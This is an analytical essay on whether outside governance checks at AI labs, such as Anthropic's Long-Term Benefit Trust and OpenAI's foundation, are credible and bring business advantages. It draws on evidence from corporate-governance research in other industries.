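Founder control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the holding company, so five would have to leave. KSL reports that the board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Staggered boards are a good defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Because the trust's share has no end date, Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

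The Class F share does not let the founders rewrite the charter alone. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose most charter changes and mergers before stockholders vote on them. A board majority loyal to the trust could refuse to propose a change, and the founders could vote down one that it proposed. Each side can therefore block the other on these decisions, which protects the founders as well as the trust.

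The share also strengthens the trust because outside investors can no longer assemble a majority of the votes without the founders. With a majority, they could press for a new charter or obstruct the trustees' directors. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the prospectus that ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold stock that normally carries no votes. Anthropic's outside check is now much better protected against impatient investors than against the founders.

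### How the trustees could stop a release

Accounts differ on how much power the trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions are defensible, because the trustees act mainly through the directors they choose.

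If the trustees learn that management plans a model release they consider reckless, they can advise against it. If management goes ahead, the trustees can ask the board to intervene, and four directors can order a delay or replace the chief executive. But the trust's directors do not have to do what the trustees ask. They also owe duties to stockholders, and they may honestly conclude that the release is justified.

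The trustees can then remove those directors and elect others. They would have to find people willing to join the board during a dispute, and employees might have to vote on one of the seats. This could easily take weeks, and by then the model might already be on sale. The power is better suited to a slow disagreement about the company's direction than to a quick decision about one product, which is roughly what Anthropic intended when it described a trust for extreme events.

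Trustees may be able to influence a chief executive just by threatening to use their power over the board, because a chief executive who expects to lose the board next month has a reason to compromise today. The threat works only if the chief executive thinks the trustees would carry it out and survive the reaction from staff, customers and suppliers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* cites OpenAI's crisis as a warning against assuming that real power in an AI company matches what is on paper.

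### Changing and enforcing the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment from the start and made it possible to change. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the other stockholders. The company also let large supermajorities of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), in which the trust's designers explain their work, says the required supermajority grows over time because a stronger commitment is needed as the technology becomes more powerful.

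By late 2025 there were two ways to override Anthropic's trust. One needed 85% of the voting stock. The other needed agreement from holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock, so investors could not use it without the founders. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Fried and Reiter, the Harvard scholars who wrote about "Ben & Jerry's risk", preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. The key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement.

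Letting investors end the trust protects their money if the trustees behave badly, but it also makes the trust's promises easier to undo, which should worry customers who care about safety. An 85% requirement is hard to meet in a company with many small shareholders. It is easier to meet in a private company where a few large investors and the founders own most of the stock and talk to each other regularly.

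A rule also needs someone who can sue when somebody breaks it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) lists the parties who can enforce the trust agreement: the voting trustees, the company, the founders' holding company, and outside shareholders with enough votes. An outside shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. The total excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

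If about two-thirds of Anthropic's 17 billion shares carry ordinary votes, 10% of them is about 1.1 billion shares, which would cost more than $90 billion at the IPO price of $83. Someone who first bought stock in the offering could not meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. Amazon and Google probably cannot use the rule, because their large stakes carry no ordinary votes.

The rule limits only lawsuits over the trust agreement, and shareholders can still sue on other grounds. But few people can enforce the trust, and few of those have a reason to demand more caution. An investor with $90 billion at stake is more likely to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lax. If the trustees stop insisting on safety, no customer, employee or member of the public can sue them under the agreement.

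In the signaling example, a promise separated careful labs from careless ones only if the chance of enforcement exceeded 0.625. Nobody can quantify that chance for Anthropic's trust. The chance that someone would enforce the trust's right to elect directors seems high, because the trustees can sue and a violation would be obvious. The chance that someone would force the company to test a particular model for another month seems much lower. A customer who cares about testing should therefore take little comfort from the fact that the right to elect directors is probably enforceable.

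### Who decides about a particular model

The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with individual models more directly. Before each release, a team at Anthropic analyzes whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access to the model or withhold it. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. When the company filed its prospectus, the committee's two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Loops lists both among the trust's directors.

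Management makes the decisions that the committee oversees. Under the policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its models and explain its plans for them. Sharma found that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment and the plans are adequate. Only co-founders have held these two posts, and Sam McCandlish served as Responsible Scaling Officer before Jared Kaplan.

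The one important exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems already pose. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives people outside management a real veto over decisions that rely on this argument, which is the excuse a lab under commercial pressure is most likely to use. A company losing customers to a less careful rival will be tempted to argue that holding back achieves nothing.

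Whether the veto applies depends on what counts as relying heavily on that argument. Management writes the report, and a report that emphasized the model's own safeguards instead might not need the trustees' approval. Sharma asks who makes sure the company obtains the required approvals, and how anyone would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. He recommends that boards budget for a 90-day delay before approving a launch, since a company that cannot afford to pause is unlikely to do so.

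The policy is also much easier to change than the charter. The versions Anthropic published in 2023 and 2024 let the board amend it after consulting the trust, without needing the trust's consent.

### How the pause commitment changed

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards at its level. A revision in October 2024 gave the company more freedom in how it met its standards. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders.

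The largest change to Anthropic's safety policy came in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on disclosure, through the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had done little, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow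 gradually without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's promise to pause was never binding, because nobody outside the company could force it to keep its word. Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it would have cost the company a lot of business. Kaplan makes a serious argument that the world may be no safer if a careful lab pauses and a careless one takes its customers. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was most valuable in the situation where keeping it would lose it business.

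The episode is also awkward for the trust. Whether the trustees agreed with the change or disagreed and decided it was not worth a fight, an outside body with growing power over the board did not preserve the best-known safety promise in the industry. In the trust's favor, the same revision introduced the Risk Reports, through which the trustees have their veto. The veto is narrower than the promise Anthropic gave up, but the trustees can use it, whereas nobody could enforce the promise.

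### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Since October 2025, under terms OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. Nobody at the Foundation can personally keep the gains, but its charitable budget grows with the share price, so its directors have a legitimate reason to want OpenAI to make money.

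The Foundation's safety and security committee has the more direct power. It can require the company to take precautions, up to halting the release of a model that would otherwise be allowed, without anyone having to replace a director first. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors also have to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

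The OpenAI Foundation oversees the company, but largely the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the check. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI agreed to have at least two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board within a year, but two would still be a small minority of the Foundation's directors.

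| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | Trustees who own no equity | A foundation that owns part of the company |
| Which outsiders can halt one release | The trustees, if the case for it relies heavily on rivals' risks | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Management's foothold | Founders elect three of seven directors | The Foundation and the company started with nearly identical boards |
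| Who else can enforce the check | Holders of 10% of the relevant votes for a year | The attorneys general of two states |

The last row probably shows OpenAI's greatest advantage in credibility. A public official can enforce OpenAI's commitments without owning stock or needing the directors' permission. But officials have other priorities and can agree to new terms. One person Fortune interviewed in June would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure kept it from getting a good price in an IPO.

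Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management than OpenAI's committee, but the committee has more direct power to stop a release. Neither check is clearly stronger, and a customer who wants both qualities cannot find them at either company.

### What two scorecards measured

Legal documents show who could make a company keep its promises. Two studies from 2025 examined the promises themselves and covered far more companies than the two with outside checks.

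In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had made commitments to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023. The eight commitments included testing models before release and protecting their weights, the files someone would need to run a stolen copy. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

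A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when it ranked first among the study's 16 companies, but one company's high score is very little evidence of what that check contributed. The study measured public evidence of good behavior, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't publicize it scores zero, while a company with a large communications staff has an advantage. The 16 also included businesses that do not develop the most capable models.

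The second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), is more useful here because it scored documents like the Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues judged twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fell into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. The governance criteria cover independent oversight, including whether anyone audits decisions and whether someone other than the decision-makers is responsible for challenging them.

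Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Nearly all companies failed to specify a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or how capable a model would have to be before they paused development. Anthropic revised its framework two months later, so the study does not cover its current policy.

Low scores across the industry partly support the counter-thesis and partly weaken it. They leave plenty of room for a lab to stand out by making firmer promises. But most of these companies had grown quickly with weak frameworks, so customers were evidently not demanding strong ones. A rival could also raise its score almost immediately by adopting better language.

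### A checked lab that its founders control

Anthropic, the counter-thesis's main example, is now both checked by a trust and controlled by its founders. If many customers move to Anthropic next year, people could credit the trustees or the Class F share, depending on whether they favor outside checks or strong founders. Thompson would credit the founders' sincerity, which requires neither the trust nor the share.

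Founders hold a majority of the votes at Anthropic, as they do at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but Anthropic also has a trust. This makes comparing Anthropic with the other three a slightly cleaner test of the trust's effect than before, though the companies still differ in nearly everything else. The other three have large businesses in advertising or rockets, and a hospital that chooses Claude over Google's Gemini is comparing products from very different companies.

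Comparing Anthropic with its own past is also difficult, because the founders gained their extra votes in the same transaction that brought in about $117 billion and many public shareholders. Any later change in sales, hiring or dealings with officials could come from the money or the publicity rather than the new voting structure. OpenAI has an outside check and no founder who holds most of the votes, but its chief executive survived the one serious attempt to use an earlier version of that check.

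Most evidence about Anthropic's customers, recruits and negotiations dates from before the IPO, when the founders had no extra votes. For much of that period, the trust chose only a minority of the directors, and outsiders could not read the agreement that defined its powers. Any advantage Anthropic had in 2024 or 2025 therefore predates today's arrangement and could at most have come from the earlier, weaker trust or from what people believed about it.

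## Statistical studies of companies in other industries

Two AI labs with outside checks are too few for a statistical study, but other industries have thousands of companies to compare. Economists have compared firms with more and fewer independent directors, firms controlled by founders or foundations, and firms that have and haven't signed voluntary codes. None of these arrangements is quite like Anthropic's trust, but the comparisons give some idea of how often a formal check changes what a company earns or how it behaves.

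The main difficulty is the selection effect, because companies mostly choose their own governance. If companies with independent boards earn more, the boards may have helped, or successful companies may be more willing to accept them. Conversely, a company in trouble may add independent directors to calm its shareholders, which makes the directors look harmful. The most convincing studies therefore use events, such as new laws, that change governance at some companies for reasons largely unrelated to their prospects.

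### Independent boards

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 of the largest American companies. They scored each board in early 1991 by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors, so a board with eight independent directors and two executives would score 0.6. They then compared the scores with the companies' financial performance and growth between 1985 and 1995.

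Companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest. Because the data covered years on both sides of 1991, Bhagat and Black could also test whether performance affected boards. They found that companies with low profits made their boards more independent, with no sign that this helped them. The study, published in a law journal in 2002, also cited the energy company Enron, which had eleven independent directors on its board of fourteen and had just collapsed in an accounting scandal.

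An average effect close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found such effects by using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The act required listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, and the stock exchanges soon required an independent majority on the whole board. Only companies that didn't already meet these rules had to appoint more outsiders, whether or not outsiders suited their business.

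In their 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues studied 2,897 companies, about 36% of which did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. Having to comply raised outsiders' share of the board at those companies by about 11 percentage points by 2005. The researchers also ranked companies by how hard they were for an outsider to understand. A company counted as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed with each other.

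On average, the extra outsiders made no clear difference. But when a company was easy to understand, raising their share of the board by ten percentage points increased the return on assets by 2.9 points, from a typical level of about 15%. It also increased Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, by 19%. When a company was hard to understand, the same change cut the return on assets by 3.9 points and Tobin's q by 31%. The researchers' explanation is that well-informed outsiders restrain self-serving managers, while poorly informed ones can push a company into unprofitable decisions.

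The direction of this finding is more believable than the size of the effects, which are too large to take literally. The draft estimates that giving outsiders a majority at an easily understood company would have raised its stock return over five years by 387%. Its equation also leaves out any direct effect of being hard to understand. If hard-to-understand companies did badly after the dot-com crash for other reasons, the estimated effect of their new directors would include part of that damage.

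Later results are mixed. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found that, in data from 1998 to 2007, board independence went with worse operating performance before 2002 and better afterwards. Selection could explain some of that reversal. An independent board was partly a sign that a company was in trouble, as Bhagat and Black had found, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made nearly every company add outside directors.

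AI labs seem hard for outsiders to understand, although the usual measures might miss this. Many analysts will forecast Anthropic's revenue now that it is listed, perhaps accurately, but that doesn't mean anyone outside the company can judge the dangers of its next model. The complaint that Anthropic's trustees have too little expertise in AI safety is therefore also a business concern, because outsiders who misjudge a model could delay a safe release as easily as they could approve a dangerous one. The Risk Reports should help, provided the trustees can tell when one is wrong.

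### Directors who are independent only on paper

*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that the legal definition of independence let some companies meet the new rules by reclassifying existing directors rather than replacing them. Other companies appointed new directors, but *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that they tended to replace insiders with outsiders from the chief executive's own network.

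Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, suggest identifying friendly directors by counting those who joined after the chief executive took office. As the share of these directors on the board rises, chief executives' jobs depend less on company performance, their pay rises without a matching increase in its link to results, and the company invests more. Counting only the independent directors who joined before the chief executive is a better guide to how well a board monitors management than counting all independent directors.

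By this measure, every outside director at Anthropic is co-opted, because Dario Amodei has run the company since its founding. But the measure is a poor fit for the directors whom the trustees chose. Coles and colleagues use the date of appointment as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over who gets the job, and the trustees' power to elect directors is meant to remove that influence. Their result suggests that who picks the directors matters more than whether they meet a legal definition of independence, which supports Anthropic's design. It is less favorable to OpenAI's arrangement, in which the Foundation and the company it oversees began with nearly the same board.

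A board that is more willing to fire a failing chief executive should eventually help shareholders, but better monitoring is not in itself a competitive advantage. None of these studies tested whether customers or recruits noticed the better monitoring.

### Founders with extra votes

Researchers have also studied whether companies suffer when nobody can overrule the founders. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive list of American companies with two classes of stock and unequal votes, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes but only about 40% of the claim on profits, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

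A company's value rose with the insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. A simple possible explanation is that a large share of the profits gives insiders a reason to run the company well, while extra votes protect them if they run it badly.

To deal with selection, Gompers and colleagues looked for characteristics that would make founders want control without otherwise affecting the company's value. One was whether the company bore a person's name, since they reasoned that someone who names a company after himself probably wants to keep it. When they allowed for selection in this way, the effect of votes almost disappeared, while the effect of the profit share mostly survived. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a review of this research, Adams and Ferreira (2026) doubt this approach because a personal name also suggests that a founder or family is still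 involved, which other studies have linked directly to a company's value.

The evidence from Gompers and colleagues suggests that an investor in Anthropic should worry more about the founders' pledge to give away most of their equity than about their Class F share, because the pledge will leave the founders with less money at stake in the company's success. A customer who fears that Anthropic will cut corners should find the pledge reassuring, because in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, people who cannot enjoy the profits have less reason to skimp on quality.

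The companies in that sample were also a poor match for AI labs, since many were family businesses or media firms such as newspapers. Adams and Ferreira found that about one in ten American companies that went public in 2000 had shares with unequal votes, compared with about 35% of those that did so in 2025. Technology companies with venture backing and a founder in charge account for much of the recent growth.

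Results are more favorable to founders in studies that include these younger companies. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, matched 563 companies that went public with two classes of stock between 1980 and 2019 to similar companies with one class. At the end of the year they went public, the two-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted roughly six years and then turned into a discount. Only two-class companies with a fairly young founder in a top job had the premium at the start.

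Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern among 920 companies between 1971 and 2015. When young companies announced a switch to two classes of stock with unequal votes, their share prices rose by about 3.5% more than expected, while those of mature companies fell. When mature companies announced a return to equal votes, their share prices rose by 4.4%, while those of young companies barely moved. Founder control seems to be most valuable while the founder knows things about the business that investors don't.

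Selection could still explain the early premium. A company in high demand among investors can get both a high price and generous terms for its founders. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), also included in the review, found that founders were more likely to keep control when private capital was plentiful, presumably because they could threaten to stay private. Anthropic's founders obtained their extra votes when the company went public, so their control may reflect investors' demand for the stock more than their opinion of founder control.

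Events in Belgium in the 1930s came closer to an experiment. The Brussels stock exchange printed one asterisk beside the name of each company whose shares had carried unequal votes from the start, and two beside each company that had introduced them later. According to Moortgat and colleagues (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira also discuss, the asterisks did not affect the share prices of one-asterisk companies, but the prices of two-asterisk companies fell sharply. When Parliament then abolished unequal votes in 1934, share prices rose for the two-asterisk companies and fell slightly for the others.

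The Belgian investors could presumably have looked up the voting rules before, but a mark beside the name still moved prices. This suggests that even people with money at stake may not notice a check, or its absence, until someone makes it conspicuous. Adams and Ferreira warn, however, that the study does not account for how share prices move together when a law passes.

Unequal votes also seem to protect chief executives less than critics assume. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) compared 79 venture-backed companies that had two classes of stock with similar companies that had one. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the company went public in the first group and 4.4 years in the second. But the whole gap came from takeovers, which were half as common at the companies with unequal votes. In both groups, a chief executive had about a 7% chance of leaving in a given year without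 a takeover. Adams and Ferreira found no sign of longer tenure in a larger sample.

*Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* compares companies that all have two classes of stock, which makes it the closest match to Anthropic's mixture of founder control and independent directors. It reports that companies with stronger boards were worth more, and that shareholders' rights made a difference only where the board provisions were weakest. A good board may therefore be worth having even when founders hold most of the votes. But valuable companies can also attract better directors, which alone could produce the pattern.

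### Companies that foundations own

Northern Europe has a more radical version of checked governance. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body with no owners or members, and its main purpose is usually to keep a particular company going. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk among the businesses that such foundations control. A founder who gives a company to a foundation cannot take it back. According to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), the founder and the founder's family are no longer involved in around half of the largest Danish foundations.

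Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies. The paper builds on Schelling's idea of commitment. If an owner can promise never to sell, employees and suppliers can rely on understandings that no contract covers, such as that the company will keep people on through a bad year.

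The foundation-owned companies did look more patient. The share of their assets financed with the owners' money rather than debt was 11 percentage points higher than at other companies, and they replaced managers less often. About 30% of them survived past the age of 40, compared with 10% of other companies.

Much of the survival gap comes from timing. A founder typically sets up a foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached age 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with 20% of the others. That difference is still large, but founders probably don't leave weak companies to a foundation, which could explain some of it.

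The advantage also shrinks when foundation-owned companies are compared with more similar companies. Foundation-owned companies had an average of 817 employees, compared with 38 at other companies, so Thomsen and colleagues repeated their tests on large companies and on family-owned ones. After controlling for size and profits, they found that foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family firms to close or be sold. Foundation ownership added only about 0.01 to a broader index of long-term behavior, which runs from 0 to 1.

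In ordinary years, foundation-owned companies lost slightly fewer managers than comparable family firms. After an unprofitable year, they lost about 0.07 more managers per company, roughly as many as an average company in the study lost in a year. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that families find it hard to fire their own members. The foundations seem to have left managers alone until something went wrong and then acted, which is more or less what Anthropic says it wants from its trustees.

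Thomsen and colleagues did not try to rule out selection, and they say it very likely affected their results, because founders who already think long-term may be more likely to choose foundations. They also did not test whether patience made the companies more profitable. A year later, in *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, but readers should have known about the funding from the start.

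The Danish model fits AI labs badly in one respect, which is that the leading labs need far more outside capital than they earn. Foundations don't like to dilute their ownership, so their companies grow mostly on their own earnings, and Thomsen and colleagues doubt that the form suits businesses that can't. Foundation ownership helps a brewer survive for a century, but it might have stopped Anthropic from buying enough chips to train a competitive model. Anthropic's trust avoids the problem by holding votes without owning the company, but this also makes the arrangement easier to undo than a gift to a foundation.

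### Voluntary codes with and without inspection

The White House commitments and the labs' safety frameworks resemble codes of conduct in older industries. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed environmental codes at American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. The best-known code is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical association began in 1989. The chemical industry's reputation had suffered badly after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

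Members of the chemical industry's program promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but for its first decade the program had no real penalties for those who didn't. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether it worked anyway. Lenox told a student newspaper that they had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and products (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Pollution fell across the industry, but more slowly at member companies than at others.

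Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that self-regulation programs face. The first is adverse selection, in which the most polluting companies join because they have the most to gain from looking clean. The second is that members may make less effort once they have joined. The third is that companies outside the program can benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it.

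Adverse selection makes the result harder to interpret. If companies with stubborn pollution problems were the most eager to join, members would have improved slowly even if the program had helped them a little. Comparing rates of improvement instead of levels of pollution keeps plants that are always dirty from counting against the program, but it does not correct for plants that were going to improve slowly anyway. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could not take membership as a good sign about a company than that joining made companies worse.

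King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Spence's model predicts this outcome when a careless company can make a promise as easily as a careful one.

Company codes work better when someone checks that they are followed. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify the facilities that adopt it. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with environmental law. Because facilities that choose to join may already differ from those that don't, the study first modeled which were likely to join and then estimated the effect of joining. This method works only if the model captures the reasons for joining, and a manager's personal concern for the environment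 is hard to measure. The paper attributes the effect to the standard's good reputation, which makes the certificate worth some effort to keep.

ISO 14001 certifies that a company has a system for managing pollution but doesn't limit how much it may emit. Most AI safety frameworks are similar in this respect. The ISO result suggests that even a procedural promise can change behavior if an outsider audits it.

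King came to a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), writing that effective programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. According to a federal report he cites, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care live up to its promise. The original finding therefore applies to the program's early years, before these reforms.

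Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), examined what companies gain from regulators by being open. The US Environmental Protection Agency invites companies to report their own violations and promise to police themselves, in return for lower penalties. They compared facilities that did so with similar ones that didn't. Regulators later shifted their attention away from the facilities that had reported violations. Those facilities went on to comply better with the law, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified.

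This is some of the better evidence that checked governance eases dealings with governments, though the companies had no special governance structure. They gave the agency information that was awkward to reveal, and the agency could send an inspector if it doubted them. Selection remains a problem because a company may confess when it has already decided to improve. That matters a great deal to a company hoping to benefit from the confession itself, but hardly at all to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, as long as confession is a reliable sign of improvement.

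An AI lab that publishes embarrassing test results is making a similar disclosure. But pollution inspectors know what counts as a violation and have visited thousands of plants. No government has a comparable record for AI labs, so officials have less evidence for judging whether a lab that admits to a problem is more careful than one that stays silent.

### Social responsibility and government contracts

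A government can also reward a company by buying from it. In *Competing for government procurement contracts*, Flammer (2018) studied whether American companies that did more for employees, communities and the environment won more public contracts. A simple comparison of companies would be weak evidence that these efforts helped win contracts, because a profitable company can afford both a charity program and a good bidding team.

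To test whether social responsibility helps companies win contracts, Flammer used state laws known as constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders. States passed these laws at different times. If companies became more socially responsible after their state passed one, and then won more contracts, it was less likely that winning contracts had made them more responsible. Flammer found that more responsible companies did win more contracts.

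In an earlier version, *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Flammer reports that the effect was stronger for complex contracts and in the early years of a company's relationship with the government. An agency knows least about what it will get in those cases, so it has more reason to look for signs of good character, which may help explain the effect. The effect was also stronger in competitive industries, where a reputation for responsibility could help a bidder stand out.

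Frontier AI fits this description well. The contracts are complex, many of the relationships are new, and several labs offer roughly similar products. A constituency statute also closely resembles the rules for a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted. If Flammer is right, even this mild change in the law can lead to more business by changing how companies behave. However, it gives no outsider the power to block a company's decisions.

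Many states passed constituency statutes to help their companies fend off hostile takeovers. If that protection made a company a steadier supplier, it might have won more contracts as a result, and Flammer would have wrongly attributed the extra contracts to its social responsibility. This is plausible, because the argument for foundation ownership rests on a similar link between stable owners and reliable partners.

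*CSR Communication and Firms' Ability to Win Public Procurement Contracts* (Kaddouri and Saussier, 2021) examined the large French companies in the SBF 120 stock index from 2007 to 2015. Companies that communicated more about their social responsibility won more public contracts the following year. The study measured what companies told the public, so the result is just as consistent with agencies rewarding good publicity as with agencies rewarding good works. It also relied on timing to establish which came first, and a company may well start communicating more because it plans to bid for more public work.

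Agencies' preferences can also change with the government. *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital* models American procurement as an auction in which officials care about more than price and quality, including a bidder's carbon emissions, the share of women among its leaders, its connections to China and its political alignment with the purchasing agency. Some traits that count as social responsibility may therefore have helped companies win contracts because they matched the government's politics at the time. Agencies could favor a lab for its caution under one administration and distrust it for the same caution under the next, whatever its trustees do.

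### From thousands of companies to a few labs

Even the more convincing of these effects would be almost impossible to detect among AI labs. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 companies with unequal votes to about 158 others, and Adams and Ferreira still consider the estimates potentially imprecise. Suppose an outside check raised a lab's value by 14%, as much as the early premium for founder control. A single good model release can change a lab's revenue by more than that within months, and two checked labs are too few to average out such luck.

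The studies are more useful for judging which governance mechanisms are credible. Formal independence has the weakest record, since companies with more independent directors did no better on average and many filled the seats with friends. Outside verification has a better record. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 and companies that reported their own violations behaved better afterwards, and in both cases someone outside the company could check. On this evidence, a lab that wanted its governance to win business would do better to hire an auditor with access to its models than to add another independent director.

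Another reason to apply the results cautiously is that the effects were slow to appear. The discount on founder control appeared about seven years after a company went public, and the Danish survival gap took decades to emerge. If the same timetable applied to Anthropic, a discount for the founders' extra votes would appear in about 2033. Most customers and recruits are making decisions about the next year or two, and over that period the evidence from other industries slightly favors founder control over the alternatives.

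## Experiments and surveys on workers and buyers

Experiments avoid the selection effects that weaken most comparisons between companies, because researchers randomly choose who learns what about an employer or a product. They can't randomly assign boards to AI labs, but they can tell a random group of workers about an employer's good works and see whether that group asks for less pay than workers who weren't told.

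### The pay that workers ask for

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports experiments on two online labor markets. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for a few cents, Burbano posed as a company that needed images interpreted. While workers waited to hear whether they were eligible, 342 read about the company's donations to charity and 92 did not. All then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. The company picked a payment at random, and anyone who had asked for more lost the job, so workers had reason to answer honestly.

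Workers who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents requested by those who had not. This difference is only marginally significant. The effect was clearer among the best workers, those with perfect approval ratings. Without the message about donations, they asked for about 7 cents more than others, and the message reduced that premium by about 6 cents.

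The other experiment used a real start-up that was hiring freelancers for data entry on Elance, where jobs paid tens or hundreds of dollars. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid an average of $73, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids account for part of this $58 gap, which fell to about $30 after Burbano removed extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may have impressed some applicants more than the social goals did.

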